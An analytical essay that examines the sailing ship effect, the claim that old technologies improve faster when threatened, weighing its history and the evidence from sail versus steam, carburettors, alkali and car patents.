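# The sailing ship effect and judging technological discontinuities

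## The claim and its origins

The sailing ship effect is the claim that an established technology improves faster once a new technology threatens to replace it. The standard example comes from nineteenth-century shipping. Steamships began to appear in the 1820s, but sailing ships kept improving for decades, and shipyards were still building very large steel-hulled ones around 1900. On the usual account, the threat from steam drove builders and owners to improve sailing ships. In this example, sail is the incumbent, the technology already in use, and steam is the entrant. The claim matters for judging whether a new technology was a sudden jump, because the size of a jump is measured against the earlier technology, and that comparison changes if the incumbent improves faster under threat.

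Economic historians still dispute whether the sailing ship effect occurred, even in sailing ships. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, argues from shipping statistics and maritime history that it did not. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, argue that competition from steam led to unexpectedly large advances in sail.

### Gilfillan and Ward

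The idea goes back to S. Colum Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention. In 1935 he turned his doctoral dissertation into two books, a theoretical one called *The Sociology of Invention* and a case study called *Inventing the ship*. The case study follows the vessel from the floating log to the rotor ship, which uses tall spinning cylinders to catch the wind. There he called it “paradoxical, but on examination logical” that sail should flower just before its extinction, and wrote that this late flowering “was partly vouchsafed by her supplanter, the steamer”.

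That claim is more modest than the one that later appeared in textbooks on innovation. Gilfillan wrote “partly” and named no motive in that sentence. Steamers might have led to better sailing ships by frightening sailing-ship builders, but they might equally have done so by giving shipyards practice with iron, or by towing sailing ships in and out of harbour.

W. H. Ward gave the effect its name in 1967, in a short article in the bulletin of the British Institute of Physics and Physical Society. Later accounts credit him with a striking comparison: sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship arrived than in the 300 years before. Taken at face value, this means that the average rate of improvement rose more than sixfold. It is hard to know what to do with such a figure without some way of counting improvements. (Is a larger hull one improvement, and a smaller crew another?)

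An average over three centuries also doesn't show when the earlier improvements came. Suppose shipbuilders made 30 improvements in the 300 years before steam and 31 in the 50 years after. The average rate rises about sixfold, from 0.1 a year to 0.62. But if 20 of the earlier 30 came in the last 50 years before steam, builders were already making 0.4 a year in that period, and the rate rose by only about half after the steamship arrived.

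### From conjecture to stock example

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg brought the idea into economics. According to *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick, Nienaber and colleagues, 2016), his 1972 papers gave it a precise economic meaning and added several cases in which people put new effort into an old technology after a competitor appeared. In 1976 he wrote more generally that the threat from a rival technology seemed often to have produced gains in efficiency more effectively than the diffuse competition among firms within one industry.

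Pearson (2006), in *The Sailing Ship Effect and its Potential Influence on Energy Transitions*, quotes Rosenberg's concession that nobody can say with authority that builders were responding to steam, since nobody knows what the sailing ship of the 1880s would have been like without that competition. Rosenberg still thought the idea “a reasonable conjecture”.

Roy Rothwell and Walter Zegveld claimed in 1985 to have found the effect in the nineteenth-century alkali industry, where an older chemical process competed with a newer one. Richard Foster, a management consultant, presented it in 1988 as a significant source of innovation. James Utterback used it in the mid-1990s to argue that threatened firms “do not always sit back and watch their markets disappear”. He gave two American examples, gas lighting competing with Edison's electric lamp and naturally harvested ice competing with machine-made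 ice. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, names all of these writers, along with Rosenberg, as sources of a repeated claim that he thinks is mistaken. He argues that the effect is probably rare, if it occurs at all.

Despite his doubts, the idea became a definition. The blog post *Sailing Ship effect* quotes a 2013 paper by Bergek and colleagues that defines the term as “the improvement of old technology as a response to technological discontinuities” and cites only Gilfillan's book for it. This definition drops Gilfillan's “partly” and, with the words “as a response”, makes the cause part of the term's meaning. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, who defend the effect, complain in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (2021) that their colleagues took it for granted and seldom defined or investigated it.

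De Liso (2026), in *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly*, still describes the concept's audience as niche. But the concept has reached energy policy. If makers of fossil-fuel technology respond to cleaner rivals by cutting costs, then, as Pearson points out, governments must pay larger subsidies to make the rivals competitive, and forecasters who ignore the response will overestimate how quickly the rivals spread.

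### Sequence and cause

Much of this literature conflates the observation that the incumbent technology improved after the entrant appeared with the causal claim that it improved because the entrant appeared. Firms rarely stop working on a product as soon as a rival arrives, so almost any technology that takes decades to lose its market will improve somewhat in that time. Howells makes the related complaint that people who know only superficially how one technology replaced another can easily misread the history.

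Scholars also disagree about how much the causal claim includes. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, apply the term when people improve the old technology intentionally and as a consequence of the new one's emergence, and they italicise both conditions. Howells likewise looks for a deliberate acceleration of innovation. Others define the effect more broadly. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), a study of competing car powertrains, counts "try harder" and "spillovers" as two versions of it, and Pearson adds a third explanation, selection. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact about a ship and still disagree about whether it illustrates the effect.

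The narrow definition seems better. Under it, the sailing ship effect occurs when the threat from an entrant leads people to deliberately put more effort into the incumbent technology, which then improves faster. The other mechanisms become rival explanations, and evidence can at least in principle decide among them. Under the loose definition, it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the effect.

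Pearson takes from Howells a puzzle about the idea that firms deliberately improved the old technology in response to the new one. If shipowners already competed hard with one another, they should have adopted every worthwhile improvement before steam arrived, so it is unclear why any were left to adopt. It is also unclear why a threatened firm would invest heavily in the old technology when it could switch to the new one or leave the business. Daniel Snow, who studied the carburettor's “last gasp” against electronic fuel injection, answers that trying harder makes sense where competition is imperfect and where leaving or switching is expensive.

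Sick and colleagues explain why this response can make sense for carmakers. Carmakers' factories and distribution networks suit the combustion engine, fuel stations and repair services have grown up around it, and drivers know and trust it. A manufacturer may therefore do better by refining its existing engine than by starting again with a technology that earns little so far. This answers the objection that threatened firms would be irrational to improve their old technology, though it doesn't prove that they do so in response to the threat.

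Spillover is improvement of the incumbent through parts, materials or knowledge developed for the entrant. Pearson's examples include iron hulls on sailing ships and electronic components in carburettors. Here the entrant does cause the improvement, but no one has to feel threatened; a builder fits the new part because it is available and works. Pearson adds the condition that the entrant's arrival must have been necessary for the new component, since otherwise users of the incumbent could have adopted it without the entrant.

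Deliberate responses are not always easy to distinguish from spillovers. Pearson cites the Welsbach mantle, a sleeve that glows brightly in a gas flame, as the gas industry's response to the electric lamp, and a few pages later lists it as a spillover. It could be both. A gas company might have looked for a better lamp because of Edison and then found one by using incandescence, a principle that electric lighting had made familiar.

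Selection is a rise in the incumbent's average performance that happens because its weakest units or uses drop out, and it requires no technical progress. In a fleet of 100 sailing ships, for example, half might be coasters of 200 tons and half ocean carriers of 1,000 tons, which makes the average 600 tons. If steamers take over the coastal trade and owners scrap the coasters, the average rises to 1,000 tons although nobody has built a better ship. This is a concern for any study that uses fleet averages. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, for instance, measure technical progress by the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamships between 1865 and 1914.

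Growing demand could also have improved sailing ships without any influence from steam. Larger hulls carry cargo more cheaply per ton, so an expansion of world trade would give owners a reason to order larger ships of every kind. Sail and steam would then advance together, and a historian who looked only at those two might think one caused the other to improve. Damásio and Mendonça include Britain's gross domestic product in their statistics for a similar reason, because ships are expensive investments and orders rise and fall with the economy. Regulation can have a similar effect in the car industry, where a limit on emissions pushes manufacturers to work on both petrol engines and electric motors.

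Owners of sailing ships also competed with one another, and would have wanted bigger and cheaper vessels for that reason alone. Rosenberg judged that such rivalry among users of an established technology is often a weaker pressure than competition from a new one, but this is an empirical claim that needs testing case by case.

The simplest alternative explanation is that sailing ships were already improving. Damásio and Mendonça cite earlier research that found significant gains in the speed of British sailing ships during early industrialisation, and rapid technical progress in sail during the first half of the nineteenth century. If that pace continued, the sailing ship effect isn't needed to explain the advances of later decades.

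### What a proof would need

To establish the effect in a particular case, a historian would have to show when the entrant became a threat, how fast the incumbent was improving before then, that it improved faster afterwards, and the motive or mechanism by which the threat caused the change.

It is harder to say when steamships became a threat to sailing ships than when they were invented. Filatrella and De Liso date the first steamships to the 1820s, but for a long time steamships did not compete for most of the work that sailing ships did. Damásio and Mendonça describe half a century of learning, in which operators tried steam on rivers and lakes, used it for ferries and tugs, and then moved into mail and passenger lines. British builders had settled on a standard design, an iron hull with a screw propeller, by the 1850s, but steamships did not become capable of carrying freight over longer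 distances until the early 1860s.

The choice of date therefore moves the threat by some forty years. An improvement to sail in the 1840s counts as a response to steam if we use the early date, but as evidence that sail was already improving if we use the late one. If Ward's 50 years start in the 1820s, most of them passed before steam could threaten sail on long routes. A defender of the effect can fairly reply that people react to threats they see coming, and Rosenberg did write of an “imminent” threat. But supporting that reply requires evidence of what shipowners expected at the time, which the launch date of a steamer does not provide.

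The baseline trend is the incumbent technology's past rate of progress, used to estimate how it would have improved without the entrant. A diagram in Filatrella and De Liso's paper illustrates why this baseline matters. The entrant starts below the incumbent and climbs. If nobody improves the incumbent, the entrant overtakes it early; if the incumbent's makers respond, the entrant overtakes it later and at a higher level of performance. In the model behind the diagram, a firm without rivals spends nothing on research, so the incumbent would not have improved without the entrant, and the whole delay can be attributed to the sailing ship effect. Real incumbents usually improve even without a threat, so ordinary progress accounts for part of the delay and the effect only for the rest.

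Extrapolation can mislead in the other direction too. Technologies tend to become harder to improve as they approach their physical limits, so the incumbent's progress might have slowed without the threat. In that case, steady progress after the threat appeared would reflect a real response but look like a continuation of the old trend. This is Rosenberg's difficulty again, since nobody can observe how sailing ships would have developed by the 1880s without steam, and a trend line can only estimate it.

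Progress before and after the threat has to be compared on the same measure, preferably using newly built ships or comparable ships on the same route, because a fleet's average can rise just because its worst ships leave. Even a clear acceleration at the right date could have other causes, such as iron supplied by steam technology or a trade boom in the same years.

Statistics can narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Damásio and Mendonça use, among other methods, a Granger test to check whether the growth of steamships helps predict the later growth of sailing ships. A positive result would be evidence against pure coincidence. It would not distinguish a deliberate response from a spillover, because in both cases the change in steam comes before the change in sail. Telling them apart requires evidence closer to the decisions, such as what builders wrote about steam, where firms spent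 their research money, which patents they filed and when, and where a new component came from.

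## The evidence from ships: sail against steam

Steam took over the sea routes roughly from shortest to longest, mainly because of coal. Wind was free, but a steamship's owner had to buy coal and give up cargo space to carry it. Longer voyages needed more coal, which left less room for cargo. According to Transport Geography's *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, a steamship built in 1855 needed about 40% of its cargo space for the coal to cross the Atlantic, so the crossing lost money.

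The iron screw steamer of the 1850s did not remove this handicap. Kaukiainen (2004) writes in *Coal and Canvas* that in 1865 the longest route on which steamers could compete for bulk cargo was the Mediterranean fruit trade, at roughly 3,000 miles. Engineers then cut fuel consumption with compound engines, which expand the same steam in two stages, and later with triple-expansion engines. Kaukiainen cites estimates by the economic historian C. Knick Harley that in the early 1870s, moving a million tons of cargo one mile by steamer cost £100 on a journey of 1,000 miles, £111 on one of 5,000 miles and £114 on one of 10,000 miles.

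The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, helped steamers reach South Asia at a profit in the 1870s. On the route to Australia, steamers did not dominate the transport of ordinary emigrants until the 1880s. Hatton (2024), in *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85*, points out that they had nowhere to take on coal in the 5,000 nautical miles between the Cape of Good Hope and Australia. Sailing ships carried Australian wool until about 1900, and they also continued to carry cheap bulk cargoes such as grain, nitrates and guano.

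Sail's long survival doesn't by itself show that sailing ships got better. Hatton quotes the historian Gerald Graham, who in 1956 placed the sailing ship's greatest days between 1850 and 1875. He thought sail survived partly because of improvements in building sailing ships, but “chiefly” because engineers took so long to develop an effective high-pressure engine for iron ships.

### Did sail and steam compete?

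Howells re-examined two standard examples of the sailing ship effect in detail and found it in neither. One reason to doubt the effect in ships is that sail and steam mostly served different markets while sail was improving. If a steamship could not carry wool from Australia at a profit, the builder of a wool clipper was competing only with other sailing ships.

Records from Barcelona fit this argument. In *From Sail to Steam*, Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau (2025) collected records of nearly 70,000 arrivals at the port between 1795 and 1915 from a local newspaper. In 1860, almost all the steamers from European ports had come about 500 kilometres, while many sailing ships had come much further. By 1880, steamers were also fairly common on voyages of 2,000 to 4,000 kilometres.

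The separation was never complete, though. Hatton notes that by the 1860s steamers reached Australia about as quickly as sailing ships. High costs mostly limited steamers to cabin passengers, mail and valuable goods, but a sailing-ship owner who lost those customers could reasonably have feared losing the rest.

Steam also created work for sailing ships. According to *The collier problem*, a study of the ships that carried coal, sailing vessels supplied the stations where steamers refuelled. An owner might therefore have ordered a larger sailing ship because steam was doing well, without seeing steam as a threat.

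### The dispute over dates

Mendonça rejects the effect because he concludes that sailing cargo ships modernised before the steamship became an effective competitor. He bases this on quantitative evidence and a systematic review of maritime history. If he is right, competition from steam can't explain the modernisation, unless owners were acting on a threat they saw coming.

De Liso and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a new statistical analysis. They treat the contest between sail and steam as lasting about 60 years. They say that only one earlier work had studied it quantitatively, and that this work found no evidence of the effect. They presumably mean Mendonça's article, although Damásio and Mendonça had by then published two more statistical studies of sail and steam.

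Part of this disagreement may be about whether the contest began with the first steamships of the 1820s, to which Filatrella and De Liso link sail's faster improvement, or with long-distance steam freight in the early 1860s. The clippers of the 1850s appeared some thirty years after the first of these dates but before the second. A statistical test might show when sailing ships began to improve faster, but not when shipowners began to worry about steam.

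### Does steam's growth predict sail's?

Damásio and Mendonça tested the relationship between sail and steam in two periods. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (2018, published as a journal article in 2019) covers 1814 to 1865, and their 2022 article covers 1865 to 1914. For both periods, they used yearly figures for the British merchant fleet to calculate the average tonnage of sailing ships and of steamships, and how fast each average grew from year to year.

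They began with Granger tests. Suppose we forecast this year's growth in the average sailing ship from last year's growth in sail and in the economy. We then add last year's growth in steam. If the forecast improves by more than chance would explain, steam “Granger-causes” sail. The name is a little misleading, because one thing can help predict another without causing it. (A falling barometer helps predict a storm.)

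These tests found no link between sail and steam in either direction, in either period. For 1865–1914, Damásio and Mendonça report p-values of about 0.47 and 0.61 for the two directions. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if none exists, so values this high are no evidence of a link. An extra percentage point of growth in steam was even associated with an estimated 0.05 points less growth in sail the next year, but the standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could easily be zero or slightly positive.

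The tests could have missed a slow response. They use a lag of only one year, because that did better than longer lags on standard statistical criteria. But a shipowner alarmed by steam in 1870 would have needed time to order a better ship and have it built, and one new ship hardly changes a whole fleet's average.

Damásio and Mendonça then tried a type of Markov chain, a model that can detect less regular links. They sorted the years into five equal groups by how fast the average sailing ship grew, from very slow to very fast, and did the same for steam and for the economy. Next they counted how often one group followed another, such as how often a slow year for sail followed a very fast year for steam. The model uses three tables of these counts to forecast sail's group from the previous year's groups for sail, steam and the economy. It weights each table by how much it helps the forecast.

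The weights for the links between sail and steam were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

| Period | Steam's past as a predictor of sail | Sail's past as a predictor of steam |
|---|---|---|
| 1814–1865 | 7.94 (4.98) | 10.28 (4.71) |
| 1865–1914 | 5.47 (1.96) | 7.07 (4.03) |

Only two of these weights, 10.28 and 5.47, are statistically significant at the 5% level. Damásio and Mendonça conclude that sail led steam before 1865 and that steam led sail afterwards. They read the earlier result as evidence that steamships benefited from progress in sail, and contrast it with accounts in which sail reacts to a threat. For the later period, they describe the sailing ship as on the defensive, reacting to steam.

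This change of leader is uncertain because the estimates are too imprecise to show that influence ran mainly one way in either period. In the later period, the estimated weight for sail's influence on steam is larger than the weight for steam's influence on sail, and it falls short of statistical significance only because its standard error is twice as large. The estimated weight for steam's influence on sail is also higher before 1865 than after.

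There are also very few observations. Fifty years of data give 48 pairs of consecutive growth rates, and each table has 25 cells, so the average cell contains about two cases. The tables and the weights also come from the same years. If steam happened to grow fast in the year before each of two slow years for sail, the table would include this as a pattern, and the pattern would then appear to help predict those same two years. Some of the weight on steam could therefore be due to chance. One could check this by shuffling the steam figures into a random order many times and counting how often the model still produced a weight as large as 5.47.

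Even if the link is real, a positive weight means only that knowing steam's previous group helps to forecast sail's next one. The weight could be just as high whether sail usually grew faster or slower after fast years for steam, and slower growth would be the opposite of the sailing ship effect. Damásio and Mendonça do not report which pattern they found.

A real link between the growth of steamers and sailing ships could also have causes other than fear of steam. Damásio and Mendonça cite maritime historians who attribute the growth of both kinds of ship to new hull materials and framing methods. If shipyards usually built larger iron or steel hulls for steamers first and for sailing ships a year or so later, steam's growth would predict sail's. The link would be a spillover if the yards had developed the methods for steamers, or the result of a common cause if they had developed them for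 ships in general.

Selection could produce the same pattern. If steamers took over some coastal routes one year and owners scrapped their small sailing coasters the next, the average size of sailing ships would rise just after steam advanced.

Tonnage is also an imperfect measure of progress. Damásio and Mendonça note that the very large steel sailing ships built around 1900 were hard to manoeuvre and to manage in storms.

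### Sail before steam was a threat

Voyage records measure performance more directly and go back further. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017) uses daily logbook entries from ships of the British East India Company and the Royal Navy. The entries give each ship's position and the strength of the wind, so speeds can be compared in similar winds. Without this comparison, a few windy years might have looked like progress in shipbuilding.

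Kelly and Ó Gráda found that East India Company ships sailed at about 3.4 knots (nautical miles per hour) in a moderate breeze in 1750 and 4.4 knots by 1829. Their speed rose from 4.5 to 5.9 knots in a fresh breeze but hardly changed in light winds. Kelly and Ó Gráda credited better sails and rigging, and stronger hulls, which allowed captains to set more sail without taking on water or risking a capsize.

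Their later publications revise some of these findings. The journal version, *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750-1830)* (2018), dates the rise to after the 1770s and gives a leading role to copper plating, which kept weed and barnacles off the hull. A shorter summary, *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (2018), puts the total gain in East India Company ships at about half rather than a third. In each version, most of the progress came before steamships could have threatened these ships.

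It is less clear that ordinary merchant ships kept pace. The navy and the East India Company cared little about expense, but Kelly and Ó Gráda think merchant ships on the competitive North Atlantic route fell well short of the best available technology. They also cite Harley's finding that freight rates on that route stayed flat until steamships arrived in the 1850s. Dutch East India Company ships also barely improved, with voyages to Asia becoming only about 10% shorter between 1595 and 1795.

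But some commercial ships improved quickly. From 1819, American packets, which carried passengers and freight between New York and Liverpool, sailed much faster than the British mail ships. In the 1820s the packets took 62 days on average for the outward and return crossings together, and by the late 1830s the ships of one line took 51. These figures overstate the improvement somewhat, because the later one covers only a single fast line. Steamers could not yet carry ordinary freight across the Atlantic at a profit.

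### Voyages to Australia and Barcelona

The Australian records cover the years in which steam became a serious competitor. Hatton found that emigrant voyages from Britain to Sydney took 125 days on average in 1837–41, 101 days in 1857–61 and 87 days in 1877–81. The average fell by 24 days (19%) in the first twenty years and by 14 days (14%) in the next twenty. If competition from steam had driven the improvement, we might expect voyage times to fall faster as steamers improved, but they fell more slowly.

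Some of the early gain came from changes in route rather than better ships. Before mid-century, many captains stopped at the Cape. Later captains usually sailed direct and took a shorter route through the strong westerly winds of the far south. John Towson, a Liverpool navigation expert, promoted this route with tables he published from 1848.

To find out how much the ships themselves mattered, Hatton studied 311 direct emigrant voyages to Adelaide between 1848 and 1885. Voyage times fell by about five and a half days per decade. For this study, he counted a ship as a clipper if it was at least five times as long as it was broad. Clippers arrived more than a week sooner than other ships of the same size, age, rig and hull material. Once he accounted for all these features, almost no downward trend remained. But better ships may also have made better routes possible. On voyages to Melbourne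 between 1854 and 1862, for which he had the ships' tracks, clippers were faster partly because they could use the stormy southern route.

Sailing ships did improve in this period, but Hatton gives several reasons unrelated to steam. Britain had long based port dues on a tonnage figure calculated only from a ship's length and breadth, which rewarded owners for ordering deep, narrow, flat-bottomed ships. Parliament changed the rule in 1836 to measure volume instead, but did not make the new method compulsory until 1855. British shipbuilders also lost some protection from foreign competition in 1849, and the Australian gold rush of the early 1850s created a sudden demand for fast ships.

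The Barcelona records give a different picture of sail. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the average sailing ship arriving there grew from 47 tons in 1825 to 175 tons in 1915, while the average steamship grew from 164 to 1,020 tons. The 1825 steam figure comes from the only steamer in their records for that year, so the sixfold growth of steam is a rough figure at best. Sailing ships became larger, but two dates can't show whether they grew faster once steam became a threat. Selection may also have contributed to the increase, because by 1910 steamers made up more than 80% of arrivals and the remaining sailing ships need not have resembled those of 1825.

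Sailing speeds into Barcelona hardly changed over the century. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues calculated them from the shortest sea route, and their draft does not yet allow for winds. More than half of the arrivals came from other Spanish ports, and steam competed first on short routes like these. If fear of steam led people to build faster sailing ships, we would expect to find them on these routes. Instead, the clear gains in speed came on the route to Australia, where steam took longest to replace sail. A defender of the effect could reply that a clipper hull is of little use to a small coaster, or that owners on short routes saw no point in competing with steam.

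### Ward's comparison

Ward's claim that sail improved more in the 50 years after steam arrived than in the previous 300 may still be true on some measures. Measured by freight rates or Dutch voyages to Asia, sail made little progress before steam, so almost any later improvement looks like a large acceleration. British speeds show a much smaller acceleration. East India Company ships became a third to a half faster in the 80 years to 1830. The Sydney figures imply that average speeds rose by about 44% in the 40 years to 1880, if we treat shorter voyage times as higher speeds. That is roughly twice the earlier yearly rate, and it includes the gains from better routes and fewer stops.

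More than half of the reduction in Sydney voyage times came before 1860. The threat of steam could explain those gains only if it already worried the owners of ocean-going sailing ships in the 1840s and 1850s, when steamships could not yet compete for most of their cargo. Voyage times fell more slowly after 1860, when steam was a more obvious threat.

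## Evidence from other industries and from mathematical models

Outside shipping, one of the most closely studied cases is the carburettor, which mixed fuel with air in petrol engines until electronic fuel injection replaced it. Daniel Snow uses the term "last gasp" for the rapid improvement of a technology under threat. In her summary of his 2008 article, the management scholar Rita McGrath gives other examples, such as manual typesetting threatened by computerised typesetting and steel bicycle frames threatened by aluminium ones. Snow found that the late gains came from two mechanisms, retreat and borrowing, rather than from the urgent investment by worried managers in the old technology that people usually assume.

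When an old technology retreats, selection occurs because the customers it serves badly switch first, leaving it with the uses that suit it. Retreat can also bring real progress, because a firm that serves fewer markets may learn to serve them better.

Borrowing from a newer technology is a form of spillover. According to CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?*, carburettors lasted longer because they incorporated technology from electronic fuel injection. The "feedback" carburettors of the 1980s were such hybrids. *Revisiting the feedback carburetor* (2024), an enthusiast's account, describes most of them as improved versions of the previous year's model, with electrical control of the fuel mixture. They worked well when new but badly once the control systems aged, so a test of new cars would have overstated the improvement drivers got over the life of the car.

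In later work with Nathan Furr, Snow gives the firms more credit. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied every firm in the carburettor industry over twenty years and attributed the last gasp to firms' efforts to “innovate, reallocate, and recombine”. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that firms that built hybrids learned things from fuel injection that helped their existing products. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* reports that counteroffensive strategies improved carburettor makers' performance between 1979 and 1992 and delayed the carburettor's replacement.

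Reallocating and recombining resemble retreat and borrowing, but innovating is closer to the urgent investment that Snow's 2008 article played down. The carburettor is therefore good evidence that an incumbent can improve late, but weaker evidence that extra effort on the old technology caused the improvement. American emission limits also tightened in these years, so carmakers would have needed to control the fuel mixture more precisely even if the carburettor had no rival.

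### Racing and retreating

Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, distinguish two strategies for firms that keep the old technology. A firm can race, improving the old technology to hold off the new one, or retreat to customers who still have reasons to prefer the old one. Only racing fits the usual account of the sailing ship effect.

Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, reports two of their examples of retreat. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because their low-powered signals worked better around medical equipment and interfered with it less, and many audiophiles preferred vinyl records to digital sound. Neither product had to improve to keep these customers.

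An old technology can also survive because switching is expensive. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied the move from waterpower to steam in American mills and found that few existing water mills switched. Many smaller newcomers also opened with waterpower and then became locked in. The long survival of waterpower is therefore poor evidence that water mills were getting better.

### A disputed case in the chemical industry

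In a 2021 paper, De Liso and colleagues studied contests between old and new technologies in depth to turn the sailing ship effect into a structured tool of analysis. They count an improvement to the old technology only if people deliberately sought it as the new one emerged.

The alkali industry of nineteenth-century England may not meet that standard. Manufacturers there made soda from salt by the Leblanc process until the cheaper Solvay process challenged it. Rothwell and Zegveld saw the sailing ship effect in the improvement of the Leblanc process, but Howells looked for the effect in both ships and alkali and found it in neither. According to Sick and colleagues, he showed that the alkali manufacturers' behaviour could be interpreted in other ways, and he doubted that they had intended such a strategy.

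Howells (2003), in *Competition Derived from Innovation as a Substitution Threat*, treats the alkali industry as a case of firms deciding whether to switch to a new technology. He compares it with IBM's move into computers and the move of valve manufacturers into transistors in the 1950s. He considers switching the interesting strategy for a firm whose technology later turns out to be fully replaced, and says the decision involves a lot of uncertainty.

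This suggests a simple alternative explanation for late improvements. A manufacturer that has not yet decided to switch still has to run its old plant, and small improvements to it may cost much less than a new plant. Its output figures could look exactly like those of a manufacturer improving its old plant to compete with the new technology.

### Combustion engines and electric cars

Cars are the case best documented with numbers. Sick and colleagues counted 62,422 patent families filed between 1985 and 2012, where a family groups all the patents on one invention. About half concerned combustion engines, a third battery-electric cars, and the rest hybrids and fuel cells. The researchers concluded that a temporary sailing ship effect occurred between 1995 and 2008.

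Sick and colleagues date the threat from electric cars to 1990, when California introduced rules to promote zero-emission vehicles. Electric cars were still far from replacing combustion cars. Even when Sick and colleagues wrote, there were about 400,000 electric cars worldwide and 700 million conventional ones. But carmakers could reasonably have seen the rules as a sign of what was coming.

The baseline is weak because the figures begin only five years before the rules. Sick and colleagues also compare yearly counts and shares without estimating how many combustion patents carmakers would have filed without electric cars. Patenting on combustion engines increased between the mid-1990s and 2008, but patent counts measure inventive activity, not how much engines improved.

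The timing of the increase also fits poorly with their conclusion. Combustion engines' share of the patents fell from more than 90% in 1985 to about 60% in 1995, while battery-electric cars' share rose to nearly 40%. The electric share then dropped to about 20%, and manufacturers withdrew some electric models. So carmakers increased their work on combustion engines while the electric threat seemed to be receding. When electric patents surged after 2008, combustion patents levelled off. If a stronger threat produces more effort, we would expect the opposite pattern, unless firms responded after a long delay.

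The carmakers' motive is also uncertain. California's zero-emission rules were part of a wider programme for low-emission vehicles, which could have encouraged work on both electric cars and combustion engines. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the sailing ship effect is difficult to separate from the effects of regulation and fuel prices. They also leave open whether executives intended such a strategy, and suggest surveying research managers. Without that evidence, the patents show that carmakers kept investing in the combustion engine, but don't establish that the electric car was the reason.

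### Simulating the car market without electric cars

*The hybrid dilemma*, by Amir Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi, simulates the American car market from 1985 to 2070 under seven scenarios. The inputs include real data on patents, publications, car models, regulations and sales, but the comparisons between scenarios use simulated results, even for past years.

The simulation uses Lotka–Volterra equations, originally a description of how populations in an ecosystem affect one another. For two technologies, the standard form is:

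growth of X = aX − bX² − cXY

Here X might be the amount of research on combustion engines and Y the amount on electric cars. The number a is the rate at which X grows on its own, b controls how much that growth slows as X gets larger, and c describes the influence of Y. Electric research slows the growth of combustion research if c is positive and speeds it up if c is negative.

One scenario removes battery-electric cars from the market, leaving combustion cars and hybrids. Scientific research on combustion engines is then lower than in any other scenario, as the sailing ship effect would predict. Another scenario puts combustion cars at a disadvantage by raising oil prices, taxes and some other costs to 150% of their baseline levels. Combustion research and the number of combustion car models increase, and sales fall more slowly than in the baseline.

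Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi interprets the results of the hostile scenario as evidence that incumbents try harder. But the equations don't include motives, so a negative c could represent fear of electric cars, shared components, or an outside cause that encouraged both kinds of research. The hostile scenario also raises economic growth to 150% of its baseline rate, which might help explain why sales hold up. The simulation therefore depends on the same uncertain relationships as the historical data, and we can't use it to determine which mechanism produced them.

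### A model of deliberate response

Filatrella and De Liso built a model in which the response is deliberate by construction. Firm A sells the old technology and firm B the new one. Neither can switch, and neither can borrow from the other's research, so the model excludes both spillover and the choice that interests Howells. P_A and P_B are the performances of the two technologies. In the version they simulate, performance determines A's market share, S_A:

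S_A = P_A / (P_A + P_B)

Equal performance gives each firm half the market. Firm A then chooses how much to spend on research, R_A, to maximise its profit:

profit = M × S_A − (1 + r_A) × R_A

M is the value of the whole market after production costs, which stays fixed, and r_A is the interest rate on money borrowed for research. The spending improves performance as follows:

new P_A = P_A + γ_A × R_A × exp(−L_A / (L_A − P_A))

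The parameter γ_A (gamma) measures how efficiently the firm turns research money into performance, and L_A is the technology's physical limit. The exponential term is about 0.37 far below the limit and falls towards zero as the technology approaches it, so the same spending produces less and less improvement. Firm B follows the same rules with its own values of γ, L and r, the three parameters that Filatrella and De Liso vary.

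Market share links one firm's progress to the other's spending. For a small amount of research, firm A's return on each unit of money is:

M × P_B / (P_A + P_B)² × γ_A × exp(−L_A / (L_A − P_A))

The firm invests as long as this return exceeds 1 + r_A. (The published update rule inverts the exponential, but the reported results fit this version with M = 1.) Without a rival, P_B is zero and the firm earns nothing from research.

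Suppose M is 1, γ_A is 2.55, the old technology's limit is 1 and its current performance is 0.1. At 5% interest, each unit of research money costs 1.05. It returns about 1.17 when the entrant's performance is 0.02, 2.10 when it is 0.1, and 1.57 when it is 0.3. The incumbent therefore has the most reason to invest when the entrant has just caught up, and less once the entrant has pulled ahead.

In one run, both firms have a γ of 2.55 and pay 5% interest, but the new technology's physical limit is five times the old one's. The incumbent stops improving at 0.179 and the entrant at 0.212, so the incumbent loses its lead and is left with about 46% of the market.

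The result changes if the entrant is worse at turning money into performance. Filatrella and De Liso found that the incumbent stays ahead when the entrant's γ is below about 2. With a γ of 1.5, for example, the equations give final performances of about 0.176 for the incumbent and 0.124 for the entrant, so the incumbent keeps about 59% of the market. The incumbent can also stay ahead if the entrant pays a much higher interest rate. If both firms have a γ of 2.55 and the incumbent pays 5%, this happens whenever the entrant pays more than 25%.

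These runs provide little evidence about mature technologies near their physical limits. In the run where the incumbent loses, it stops at about 18% of its limit and the entrant stops at only 4%.

Under these assumptions, a new rival can make research on an old technology profitable, so a threatened firm may be acting rationally when it pays for that research. This shows that the sailing ship effect is possible, but not that it is common.

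### How common is the effect?

The published cases can't be used to estimate how often the sailing ship effect occurs, because researchers mostly chose them after noticing that the incumbent had improved. Furr and Snow studied all the carburettor makers, not just the successful ones, but the carburettor was already a known example of a last gasp. Calculating a rate would also require counting the incumbents that faced a rival and did not improve faster.

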